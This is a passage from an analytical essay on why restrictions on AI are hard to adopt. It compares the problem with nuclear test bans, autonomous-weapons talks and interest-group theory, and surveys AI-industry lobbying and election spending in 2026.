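The first attempt to put nuclear technology under international control failed, even though only two powers really mattered. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority should own or manage all nuclear activity that could lead to weapons, and license and inspect the rest. Once the controls worked, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Baruch also insisted that no Security Council member should be able to use its veto to protect a violator.

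Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy the existing ones, all of them American, and work out controls afterwards. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

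Barrett's model predicts that two countries can reach a stable deal, so the failure has to come from something the model leaves out. The two powers were very unequal. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to give up its lead before it had any way to detect cheating. Stalin had also ordered a crash programme in August 1945, so he might have rejected any plan. The case is good evidence that having few parties is not enough when each side would have to act first and trust the other to follow.

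### The test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that the partial ban of 1963 had left legal. States negotiated it in Geneva at the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, so India was able to block the text. Australia then took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3.

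The majority vote got the treaty past India's objection but could not make India join. The treaty enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, namely those that took part in the 1996 talks and had nuclear reactors. The rule was meant to stop any country with the means to build a bomb from staying outside while the others were bound, but it gave each of the 44 a veto over the treaty's entry into force.

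The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. In October 1999 the US Senate voted 51 to 48 against ratification, which needed 67 votes in favour. When Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, the number of missing ratifications rose to nine. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed without ratifying, and India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed.

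Even so, testing nearly stopped. North Korea is the only state confirmed to have set off a nuclear explosion between 1999 and 2025, and a worldwide network of monitoring stations operates even though the treaty has not taken effect. People who think treaties matter can cite this as evidence that even a treaty not yet in force changes behaviour. Another explanation, following Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, is that the established nuclear powers had little need to test by then. Both could be true, since states can more easily honour a treaty that forbids something they have largely stopped wanting to do.

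### Autonomous weapons

The talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human control, are the closest parallel to an AI treaty so far. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so a reluctant state can prevent the others from adopting a new rule there.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Before the convention's review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a set of rules. According to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, around 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee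 had supported a call for negotiations, the International Committee of the Red Cross noted after the conference.

The conference ended after four in the morning on 21 November. Diplomats had argued for hours over a handful of words, and Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing themselves to binding rules. A group of government experts will draft an instrument and recommend its legal status, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The procedural disputes also prevented the states from reviewing how well members were carrying out the existing convention.

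The conference's Swiss president called the result a significant achievement. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". One diplomat from a country that wants new laws told Reuters that it was disappointing but could have been much worse. Another, quoted in CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, said that the military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol but that it was still possible.

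The outcome fits Underdal's law well. It went about as far as the least willing states would go, and more than 160 supporters could not push it further. It is less clear which states set that limit. Reuters attributes the weakening mainly to Russia, while activists also blamed the United States. Under a consensus rule, other reluctant states can stay quiet when one objects openly, so it is unknown whether the United States would have blocked a stronger text that Russia accepted. Tsebelis's absorption rule applies here too, so if Russia gives way in 2028, the American position may decide the result.

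### Going ahead without the reluctant states

States frustrated by a veto in one forum can negotiate in another. Some observers and former military officials now suggest doing this for autonomous weapons, Reuters reports. The model is the landmine treaty. In 1996 the members of the same convention agreed only to limited rules on landmines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a full ban on antipersonnel mines outside the convention, and they signed one in December 1997. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out.

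Supporters of a nuclear weapons ban went through the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 2021. No nuclear-armed state has joined. The General Assembly can also adopt declarations, as it did on human cloning in 2005, but they are not legally binding.

The landmine treaty required more of its members than the nuclear ban did. Most members of the nuclear ban had no nuclear weapons and no plans to get them, so joining changed little for them. Many members of the landmine treaty did have mines, and they have destroyed more than 50 million. But Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving, and they cited the threat from Russia. Going without mines had become riskier for them because Russia had never accepted the ban.

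A treaty on autonomous weapons could still cover a good deal without the main powers, because many countries can build or buy these weapons. A treaty on frontier AI without the main powers would cover almost nothing, unless its members controlled something the frontier developers need. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have some leverage of this kind, because their companies make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. But they would have to use it against the United States, which all three rely on for their defence.

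A deal among the few states that matter most avoids this problem. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They scrapped nearly 2,700 of them and let each other's inspectors watch. The agreement was deep, but it collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of breaking it. In a 1998 article, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that a group of committed states that gradually admits others can reach a deeper agreement than one that includes every state from the start. But a small group has to deal with the states outside it.

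### Would a frightened state want the treaty?

If Koonin is right that states keep agreements only while doing so requires little sacrifice, limiting an agreement to a small group of states would not solve the problem. His main example is climate policy. Cutting emissions imposes immediate costs on identifiable groups at home, while the benefits are distant and shared with countries that do nothing. He thinks the problem would be worse for AI, because a state that holds back gives up military power as well as money, and the temptation to defect would grow as AI became more decisive in war. He adds that an open democracy would visibly comply, while outsiders could not check an authoritarian state, so an agreement would mainly restrain the countries that worry him least.

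The climate record supports his argument less clearly than he suggests. Canada did leave the Kyoto Protocol, and the United States never ratified it. But Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen found in 2016 that every country that took full part in its first period, from 2008 to 2012, met its obligations, in some cases by buying credits from others. Global emissions rose anyway, because most of the growth came from countries that the treaty did not cap, and because several targets were easy to meet after the collapse of the Soviet economies. This evidence suggests that the main problems were shallow targets and narrow coverage, as Underdal and Barrett would predict, and that outright defection was less common. Similar problems could weaken an AI treaty, but a treaty among a few states could still set strict limits, whereas widespread cheating would threaten treaties of any size.

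He says that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded only where the United States and its allies kept up pressure on particular states. But a coalition that included both the United States and China could apply far more pressure.

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement relies on this. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, and they want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely, possibly for decades. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement, partly because fewer parties would then have to agree to change its terms. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Other states would join for security and access to AI infrastructure.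 The coalition could use export controls, sanctions and visa bans against states that refused, and it would disrupt dangerous projects if necessary.

The draft uses most of the devices that political scientists recommend: a small core, benefits for members and penalties for outsiders. It does less to make the core members comply. The council could sanction a smaller country, but only China could punish the United States, and vice versa. Their restraint would therefore depend on each expecting the other to resume if it did. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

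*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page accompanying Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains where the political will for a treaty could come from. They believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, including its builders, so a government that understood this would have no reason to race and would want a treaty out of fear for its own survival. They point out that North Korea built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law but has never used them, because its leaders don't want to die either. They accept that the treaty's members might have to use military force against a government that still pressed ahead, and they cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

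This reply accepts Koonin's premise that states act out of self-interest but disputes which actions serve that interest. In terms of Barrett's model, a state that expects its own success to destroy it loses nothing by holding back. It would stop even without a treaty, and would need one only to be sure that other states stop too.

Whether states would stop then depends on how likely their governments think extinction is. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a state that saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone might be reckless enough to try. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 per cent, and regard even that as an unacceptable risk. They may well be right, but 10 per cent is much closer to the 5 per cent at which some states might gamble than to the near-certainty that would make all of them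 stop. Persuading governments that the danger is real, which many officials already accept, would therefore not be enough. For the reply to hold, governments would have to be far more pessimistic than most experts are.

The draft's limits also bring back some of the losses Koonin describes. Nobody knows how large a training run has to be before it becomes dangerous, so Scher and colleagues set a low ceiling of 10^24 operations. That is a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act and about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that developers already use. A leader who was terrified of superintelligence might not fear a better version of that model at all, but would still have to give it up.

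### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI but not to restrict it. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their published texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the American version says "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese version says AI. The next exchange was due by November.

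On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue should help prevent misunderstandings between the US and China. He expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the September meeting, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

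Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, while diplomats in Geneva were still arguing about autonomous weapons. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. The Chinese account is vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

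The agreement may also require very little. Since 2012, US Defense Department policy has been that commanders must be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. If neither military planned to let AI launch major operations by itself, both can keep this promise without changing anything, and their compliance will not show whether they could keep a harder one.

The day after the meeting, Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win the AI race. Trump did not say what the guardrails would cover, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Meanwhile the US Commerce Department added restrictions on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas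 data centres. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

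## The interests that oppose restriction and those that favour it

A veto point stops a restriction only if someone makes the effort to use it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why those who make the effort are more often the few who lose from a rule than the many who gain from it.

A political victory benefits everyone on the winning side, including those who did nothing, so each member would like the others to do the work. In a small group with large stakes, one member may gain enough to pay for the whole campaign alone, but in a large group with small stakes nobody gains that much, and no single contribution makes a noticeable difference.

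Suppose a cap on AI training would cost five companies $2 billion each and be worth $60 to each of 340 million Americans. The public would gain about $20 billion, twice what the companies would lose. If a $50 million campaign could defeat the cap, any one of the five could pay for all of it and still come out $1.95 billion ahead. A citizen would have only $60 at stake and would not expect a $20 donation to change anything. Olson thought that large groups organise mainly when they can compel people to join, as some unions do, or sell members something else, as American farm groups did with insurance.

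People may free-ride even when a danger could kill them, because their incentive to act depends on how much their own effort matters as well as on how much they have at stake. Someone who sees a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill them, and values their life at $10 million, has $1 million at stake. If a letter to a senator has one chance in 100 million of averting the danger, sending it is worth one cent to them. If they care equally about the other 340 million Americans, it is worth about $3 million. Olson's result depends on people counting mainly their own gains, and members of environmental and civil rights groups plainly count gains to others too.

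### Who pays and who gains

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics: organised groups fight each other, as unions and employers do over labour law | Entrepreneurial politics: an organised loser faces a scattered public, as with car safety |
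| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics: an organised winner meets little resistance, as with many subsidies | Majoritarian politics: neither side has much reason to organise, as with state pensions |

Wilson noticed that laws do pass under entrepreneurial politics, where Olson's logic predicts they will fail. Such laws need a campaigner who can speak for the public, often after a scandal. Ralph Nader published an attack on the safety of American cars in 1965. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and Congress passed a car safety law in 1966.

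A cap on AI training looks like entrepreneurial politics, because a few developers and their suppliers would bear the costs while everyone would share the added safety. A ban on risky virus research belongs in the same category, though with much less money on the losing side, since the costs would fall on a small number of virologists and the agencies that fund them.

A ban on cloning babies harms almost nobody's interests, so its politics are majoritarian and it is fairly easy to pass. Many countries have one. But the bills that the US House of Representatives passed in 2001 and 2003 also forbade cloning embryos for research, which gave scientists and patients' groups something to lose. The politics were then no longer majoritarian, and the Senate passed neither bill. The United States ended up without a federal ban even on cloning babies, which hardly anyone defended.

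### Capture

The economist George Stigler went further than Olson, arguing in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it can keep out competitors, and that politicians supply it in exchange for votes and money. His evidence included state limits on truck weights in the 1930s, which tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks. The economist Sam Peltzman refined the argument in 1976. He argued that a politician who wants votes will favour an industry only until the next favour would lose more votes among consumers than it gains elsewhere, so an industry that faces angry voters should expect a compromise.

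In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies this reasoning to technology. He expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them, so he would rather courts applied old, general law. His worry differs from pessimism about restriction because captured politicians may produce many rules, but of the wrong kind. A rule that demands expensive paperwork from every AI developer might suit the largest developers but do little about dangerous models.

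An industry can also influence a rule without visibly lobbying. In *Delegation and Lobbying*, Groll and O'Halloran (2025) model an agency that proposes a rule and an industry that then presses for a looser one. If the law leaves the agency enough freedom, the final rule is less strict than the agency wants by β/2α, where β is how much the agency minds being lobbied and α is how expensive lobbying is for the industry.

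Suppose the agency wants 60 on the scale of strictness used earlier, α is 1 and β is 20. The agency proposes 100 and lets the industry argue it down to 50. Lobbying has lowered the rule by only 10, from the 60 the agency wanted, so an observer who saw it fall from 100 to 50 would greatly overestimate the effect of the lobbying. If β is 120 or more, the agency proposes nothing, and the industry gets everything it wants without spending anything on lobbying.

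Evidence about business influence on rulemaking is mixed. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than universities, governments and civil society groups, which counts against the theory that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical evidence. Little can be inferred from these comments about what companies tell officials in private. Tran and colleagues also cite work by Susan Yackee and others finding that businesses have disproportionate influence on the final text of federal rules.

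### What lobbying money buys

The largest study of the subject, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), found that money made surprisingly little difference. The researchers asked a random sample of Washington lobbyists what they had most recently been working on, which gave them 98 issues. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, identified the major participants on each side, and followed each issue for about four years.

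The average company in the study reported about $1 million in lobbying spending, six times as much as the average citizens' group, and had more than twice as many allies in the White House and the congressional leadership. Yet the side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52 per cent of issues, and the side that gave more to campaigns did so on 47 per cent. Baumgartner told Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine, that the researchers "were all shocked" by the results.

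Defending existing policy did help. Policy was unchanged on almost seven issues in ten after two years and on six in ten after four. Telephone companies, backed by nearly 100 groups, tried to abolish a 3 per cent tax on phone bills that dated from the Spanish-American War. Nobody organised against them, and only two members of the House voted no. But the bill ran out of time in the Senate, and by the next Congress the budget surplus that would have paid for it had gone.

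Opponents of a new restriction therefore usually start with an advantage before they spend anything. Policy still changed on four in ten of the issues sampled, usually by a lot. But that rate doesn't show how likely a strict AI law is, because the sample included minor matters, such as payments to social workers, and many changes that businesses wanted.

The finding about money also doesn't rule out that money matters a great deal to each side. Rich and poor groups often shared a side, and when one side mobilised, the other usually did too, so the effects of money could cancel out overall. Baumgartner and colleagues add that existing policy already reflects earlier lobbying, and that some issues never reach the political agenda.

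Other researchers have found larger effects. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) studied 1,779 proposed policy changes and found that the wishes of affluent Americans and organised interest groups predicted what the government did, while those of average citizens hardly mattered once the study accounted for the other two. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests that the two results fit together because a few established groups have real influence, but total spending on each side cancels out. This does not fully reconcile them, because Baumgartner and colleagues also found that support from a group on *Fortune* magazine's list of the most powerful lobbying groups did not help.

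Karam Kang's 2016 study of energy bills better explains why companies keep paying to lobby. She estimated that lobbying changed a bill's chance of passing very little, but that the average return on lobbying spending was above 130 per cent because the bills were worth so much to the companies. On that estimate, an AI developer facing a cap that would cost it billions has a strong financial reason to lobby, even though its lobbying will probably not decide the result.

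### The money in 2026

Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent a record amount on federal lobbying between July and September 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI, based on the companies' filings. These figures total $5.79 million; the $7.5 million in the headline comes from a watchdog group that counted differently. Older technology companies spend more, and Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Six of the largest companies in AI employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress, Fortune (2026) reported. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg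 Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

These are small sums for such companies. Nvidia is worth about $6 trillion and would surely spend more on lobbying if that reliably bought policy. The totals also combine spending with different aims. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a filing lists the bills a company discussed but not which side it took. Anthropic lobbies for some federal rules on AI, so its combined spending with Nvidia is a poor measure of the opposition's strength.

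Election spending is easier to assign to a side, and the advocates of regulation spent more. Public First, funded by Anthropic and other supporters of stricter rules, spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterms, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, spent at least $54 million. Its donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Elon Musk spent far more than either group, over $445 million, but AI was only one of his concerns.

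Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, as did at least 41 of Leading the Future's 48, but Leading the Future mostly backed people in safe seats. The two groups competed most directly in a New York primary in June, where Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost and blamed AI "oligarchs", although Public First had spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future.

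The episode also hurt the winning side. After protests from OpenAI's staff, Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, and the investor Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. In Florida, the group spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and came out in favour of state AI regulation. The money can still help opponents of regulation, who only need to keep 41 senators from supporting a bill. "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate," the group's spokesman said after the election.

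Olson's theory is only half right here. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) found that a company and a handful of wealthy people funded Public First, rather than millions of small donors, and that Anthropic alone supplied half of the $80 million that one of the group's committees raised. A few rich donors who care enough can therefore stand in for a scattered public, but the public's side then depends on what those donors want.

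### The state's own interests and the users'

About 40 per cent of the advocates in Baumgartner and colleagues' study were government officials. Agencies and elected officials have their own interests in a technology, and they can take part in policymaking without lobbyists. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI developers in July 2025. Counties that host data centres collect property tax from them. Presidents want growth and a rising stock market, and a rule that sank Nvidia's share price would reduce the retirement savings of millions of voters.

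Officials do not all want the same thing. In June 2026 the government moved to halt the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). An agency that defends computer networks may want limits on a model that another agency wants to buy. The argument that America must beat China also appeals less to voters than to officials. A Republican technology lobbyist quoted in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) said it "did not resonate at all" in places that mattered.

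Koonin argues that many people besides companies and generals would oppose restrictions on AI. Nuclear weapons had one main use, mass destruction, so most countries lost little of value to their citizens by giving them up. Limits on AI development would mean giving up better cancer diagnosis, faster drug discovery and higher crop yields, so oncologists, farmers, teachers and eventually every patient would oppose them. He also argues that public hostility to AI does not amount to support for such limits, since most of it concerns energy use, hiring or policing, not whether America should build more capable models.

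If Koonin is right, a cap belongs in Wilson's majoritarian cell, where the costs spread as widely as the benefits. But by Olson's reasoning, oncologists and farmers would not organise over the next model, because each of them has only a little to gain from it. A cap on development would also leave them the tools they already use, and people usually fight harder to keep something than to get it. In the NBC exit poll of November 2026, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Koonin's constituency may well grow as people come to depend on AI at work, which would make a cap harder to adopt each year, but there is not much sign of that growth so far.

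### Companies that want rules

The economist Bruce Yandle noticed in 1983 that many regulations have two kinds of supporter. His example was the laws in parts of the American South banning alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because the laws closed their legal competitors one day a week. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, while the bootleggers provided money and persistence. Industry therefore doesn't always oppose restriction, since some companies gain from a rule, usually because it costs their rivals more than it costs them.

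Critics of Anthropic see it as a bootlegger, a company that supports regulation because it would profit from it. Mother Jones (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft federal bill would let the government block dangerous models but could also preempt stricter state laws. Anthropic could also gain from a cap on training that left existing models on the market, because the companies that already had the strongest models would keep their lead.

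The comparison is imperfect, because thresholds such as the FRONTIER Act's burden the largest developers and spare their smaller competitors, which is the opposite of what a bootlegger wants. Anthropic's leaders may also simply believe what they say about the danger, and a company can be both Baptist and bootlegger. The theory suggests that a company that backs rules for profit will stop supporting them once they cost it more than they cost its rivals, which may be well short of an effective restriction.

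The rest of the industry is also divided. In July 2026 Anthropic did not sign an industry letter supporting open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. According to Simon Willison's weblog, Anthropic published its own position three days later. It denied ever seeking a ban on such models but called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which developers train a model on the outputs of someone else's model. A crackdown would also protect Anthropic from cheaper imitations of its products.

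A few days later, on 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, 2026). The signers include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter, which he calls the most important open letter in years.

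The letter is evidence against the view that AI developers always oppose restriction. Each company might prefer a slower race but be unable to slow down alone, in which case a binding rule for everyone would benefit them all. But the signers asked only for the means to slow down. Supporting research into tools places almost no burden on a company, and the signers' employers set lobbying records in the same quarter. Part of that lobbying was for cooperation, as OpenAI sought antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors. The signers' support for a bill limiting their own next model would be stronger evidence that they favour restriction.

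Opposition to data centres does not depend on backing from any company. People who live near them face higher electricity bills, noise and heat, so those who gain from a restriction are, unusually, few, close together and easy to organise. Olson would expect such a group to be effective, and the data-centre measures that voters passed in November 2026 fit that expectation. Companies have pushed back, including Anthropic, which spent at least $90,000 in California on promoting data-centre development. But a developer that cannot build in one city can try another, and most residents object more to the data centre itself than to the models trained there. These limits mainly make computing power more expensive and slower to get.

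### Do interests explain too much?

Soares took the failure to ban risky virus research as a sign that AI would be even harder to ban, but it could equally suggest that money is not the main obstacle, since the virologists had so little of it behind them.

The explanation from interests is plausible if concentration matters more than wealth. A few hundred specialists had careers at stake, officials depended on them for advice, and the public was not paying attention. But careers at stake can't be enough to defeat a restriction, because almost every technology has a few hundred people whose careers depend on it, and governments have still banned cloning babies and biological weapons.

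The advantage of the status quo may explain the virus case better. If most proposals fail regardless of who opposes them, as the telephone tax proposal did, a ban on virus research could have failed without powerful opponents. Legislators also heard real disagreement about which experiments were dangerous and whether the research helped prepare for pandemics. If this explanation is right, the AI industry's wealth adds less to the difficulty of restricting AI than Soares supposed, but defeating its lobbyists would not be enough to pass a strict law.

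AI gets far more attention than virus research did, but that may do little to help restriction. Baumgartner and colleagues found almost no relation between an issue's prominence and whether policy on it changed over four years (a correlation of 0.11). Policy did change slightly more often than not on the few most prominent issues in their sample, but three of the four that changed were major presidential initiatives.

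## How strict proposals turn into weaker ones

Opponents who cannot stop a restriction can often still get it weakened, and supporters sometimes weaken it themselves to win the last few votes. Policy dilution is the weakening of a proposal between its first draft and the version adopted. People who call a law watered down are often comparing it with something other than its first draft, such as what its supporters expected or what it would take to prevent the harm.

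A law can look weak by one of these comparisons and strong by another. Suppose a senator proposes a rule at 80 on the strictness scale used earlier. Her allies privately expect to end up with 40, and preventing the harm would take 60. If Congress passes 50, the rule is 30 points weaker than the first draft and 10 points stricter than her allies expected, but 10 points too weak to prevent the harm. If preventing the harm took only 45, the same rule would prevent it, despite being 30 points weaker than the first draft.

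Comparing a restriction with its goal is the only way to tell whether it is effective, but this is also the hardest comparison to make because people disagree about what the goal requires. Complaints about dilution tend to start from the first draft instead, because anyone can read it.

### The forms it takes

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| A weaker instrument | A bill requiring a licence to train large AI models becomes one requiring developers to publish safety plans |
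| Narrower scope | A ban on all nuclear tests becomes a ban on all except underground ones |
| Delay | A UN committee puts off talks on a cloning treaty for two years |
| Less enforcement | An agency gets the power to inspect laboratories but money for only a few inspectors |
| A voluntary version | A proposed treaty becomes a declaration that binds nobody |
| Delegation to a later body | The 2026 conference on autonomous weapons leaves experts to recommend whether new rules should be binding |
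| Adoption in exchange for overriding stronger rules | A national AI law passes on condition that it cancels stricter state laws |

Readers can compare drafts of a law to see whether a disclosure duty has replaced a licence requirement. Weak enforcement is harder to notice because the wording of the law may not change. Chatham House, a London research institute, says that most regulators lack the computing power to test frontier AI models themselves and rely on developers' own reports or voluntary access. A strict ban on dangerous models would achieve little if such a regulator had to enforce it.

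Delegation can strengthen or weaken a policy, since the later body may be stricter than the legislators who set it up. A deal to override stronger rules is riskier, because it can leave people less protected than if nothing had passed. Suppose the state where most AI developers work has a rule with a strictness of 50, and Congress replaces it with a national rule of 30. Federal law has become stricter, but those developers now face a weaker rule.

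### Laws that mainly reassure

A heavily diluted law may still satisfy the public. In *Symbols and Political Quiescence*, the political scientist Murray Edelman (1960) tried to explain why large groups so often stay quiet while smaller ones get what they want from business regulation. In his account, a small, organised group such as an industry knows which tangible benefits it wants and follows what the regulator does. The wider public is poorly organised, has vague information, and responds to signs that somebody is dealing with the threat. One law can therefore satisfy both groups if its name reassures the public and it is enforced the way the industry prefers.

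Econlib's *A Must Read* (2010) quotes Edelman's claim that antitrust policy, utility regulation and banking controls are useful to most voters "largely as symbols". Econlib takes the theory to mean that insiders stage political dramas to placate the masses while plundering them, but Edelman thought the deception could be unintentional, because officials also want to believe they have solved the problem. Fear makes the effect stronger. Matthew Cahn's discussion of policy symbols quotes Edelman's remark that anxious people are "eager for reassurance that they are being protected".

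Symbolic policy in this sense calms the public without changing anyone's conduct, so showing that a law is symbolic takes evidence that it calmed the public and that conduct stayed the same. Public quiet alone is weak evidence, because people may never have cared, they may have given up, or the law may have worked.

### The partial test ban of 1963

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll, called Castle Bravo, spread radioactive debris over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard. India called for an end to testing that year. Worry about fallout grew, and researchers in Missouri collected about 300,000 baby teeth to measure how much strontium-90 children were absorbing, a radioactive substance that builds up in bones. At first the campaign against testing concentrated on a comprehensive ban, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Partial Test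 Ban Treaty (PTBT) Signed*.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a test ban. None of them tested in 1959 or 1960, although no treaty bound them. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States soon followed. In 1962 the nuclear powers set off 178 explosions, the most in any year.

The negotiators disagreed about how to detect cheating. Outsiders could detect explosions in the air, in space or under water from a distance, but they could mistake a small underground test for an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspections on Soviet soil, and the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline* says the two sides could not agree on how many. By early 1963 the Americans were asking for seven a year and the Soviets were offering two or three.

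In July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave up his demand that the ban include underground tests, and the three countries signed a treaty on 5 August. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. According to NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty*, it allows them underground as long as no radioactive debris crosses a border. The exception also helped President Kennedy at home, because the American military chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the country kept up a vigorous programme of underground tests. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

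| | Up to the end of 1963 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Explosions in the atmosphere | 459 | 69 |
| Explosions underground | 141 | 1,387 |
| All explosions | 600 | 1,456 |
| Average yearly dose from fallout, worldwide | 0.11 millisieverts at its peak in 1963 | under 0.006 millisieverts in the 1990s |

The test counts come from adding up the yearly figures in Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. The doses are estimates by the UN's scientific committee on radiation, in *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*. (The committee counts more tests, because it counts each bomb separately when several exploded at once.)

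Nuclear testing increased after the Partial Test Ban Treaty, from an average of about 32 explosions a year up to 1963 to about 52 a year from 1964 to 1990. Fallout, however, almost disappeared. Even at its peak, it had added only about a twentieth to the average person's natural radiation dose of roughly 2.4 millisieverts a year, though people living near the test sites received far more. France and China, which had not signed the treaty, carried out all 69 of the later explosions in the atmosphere, the last in 1980.

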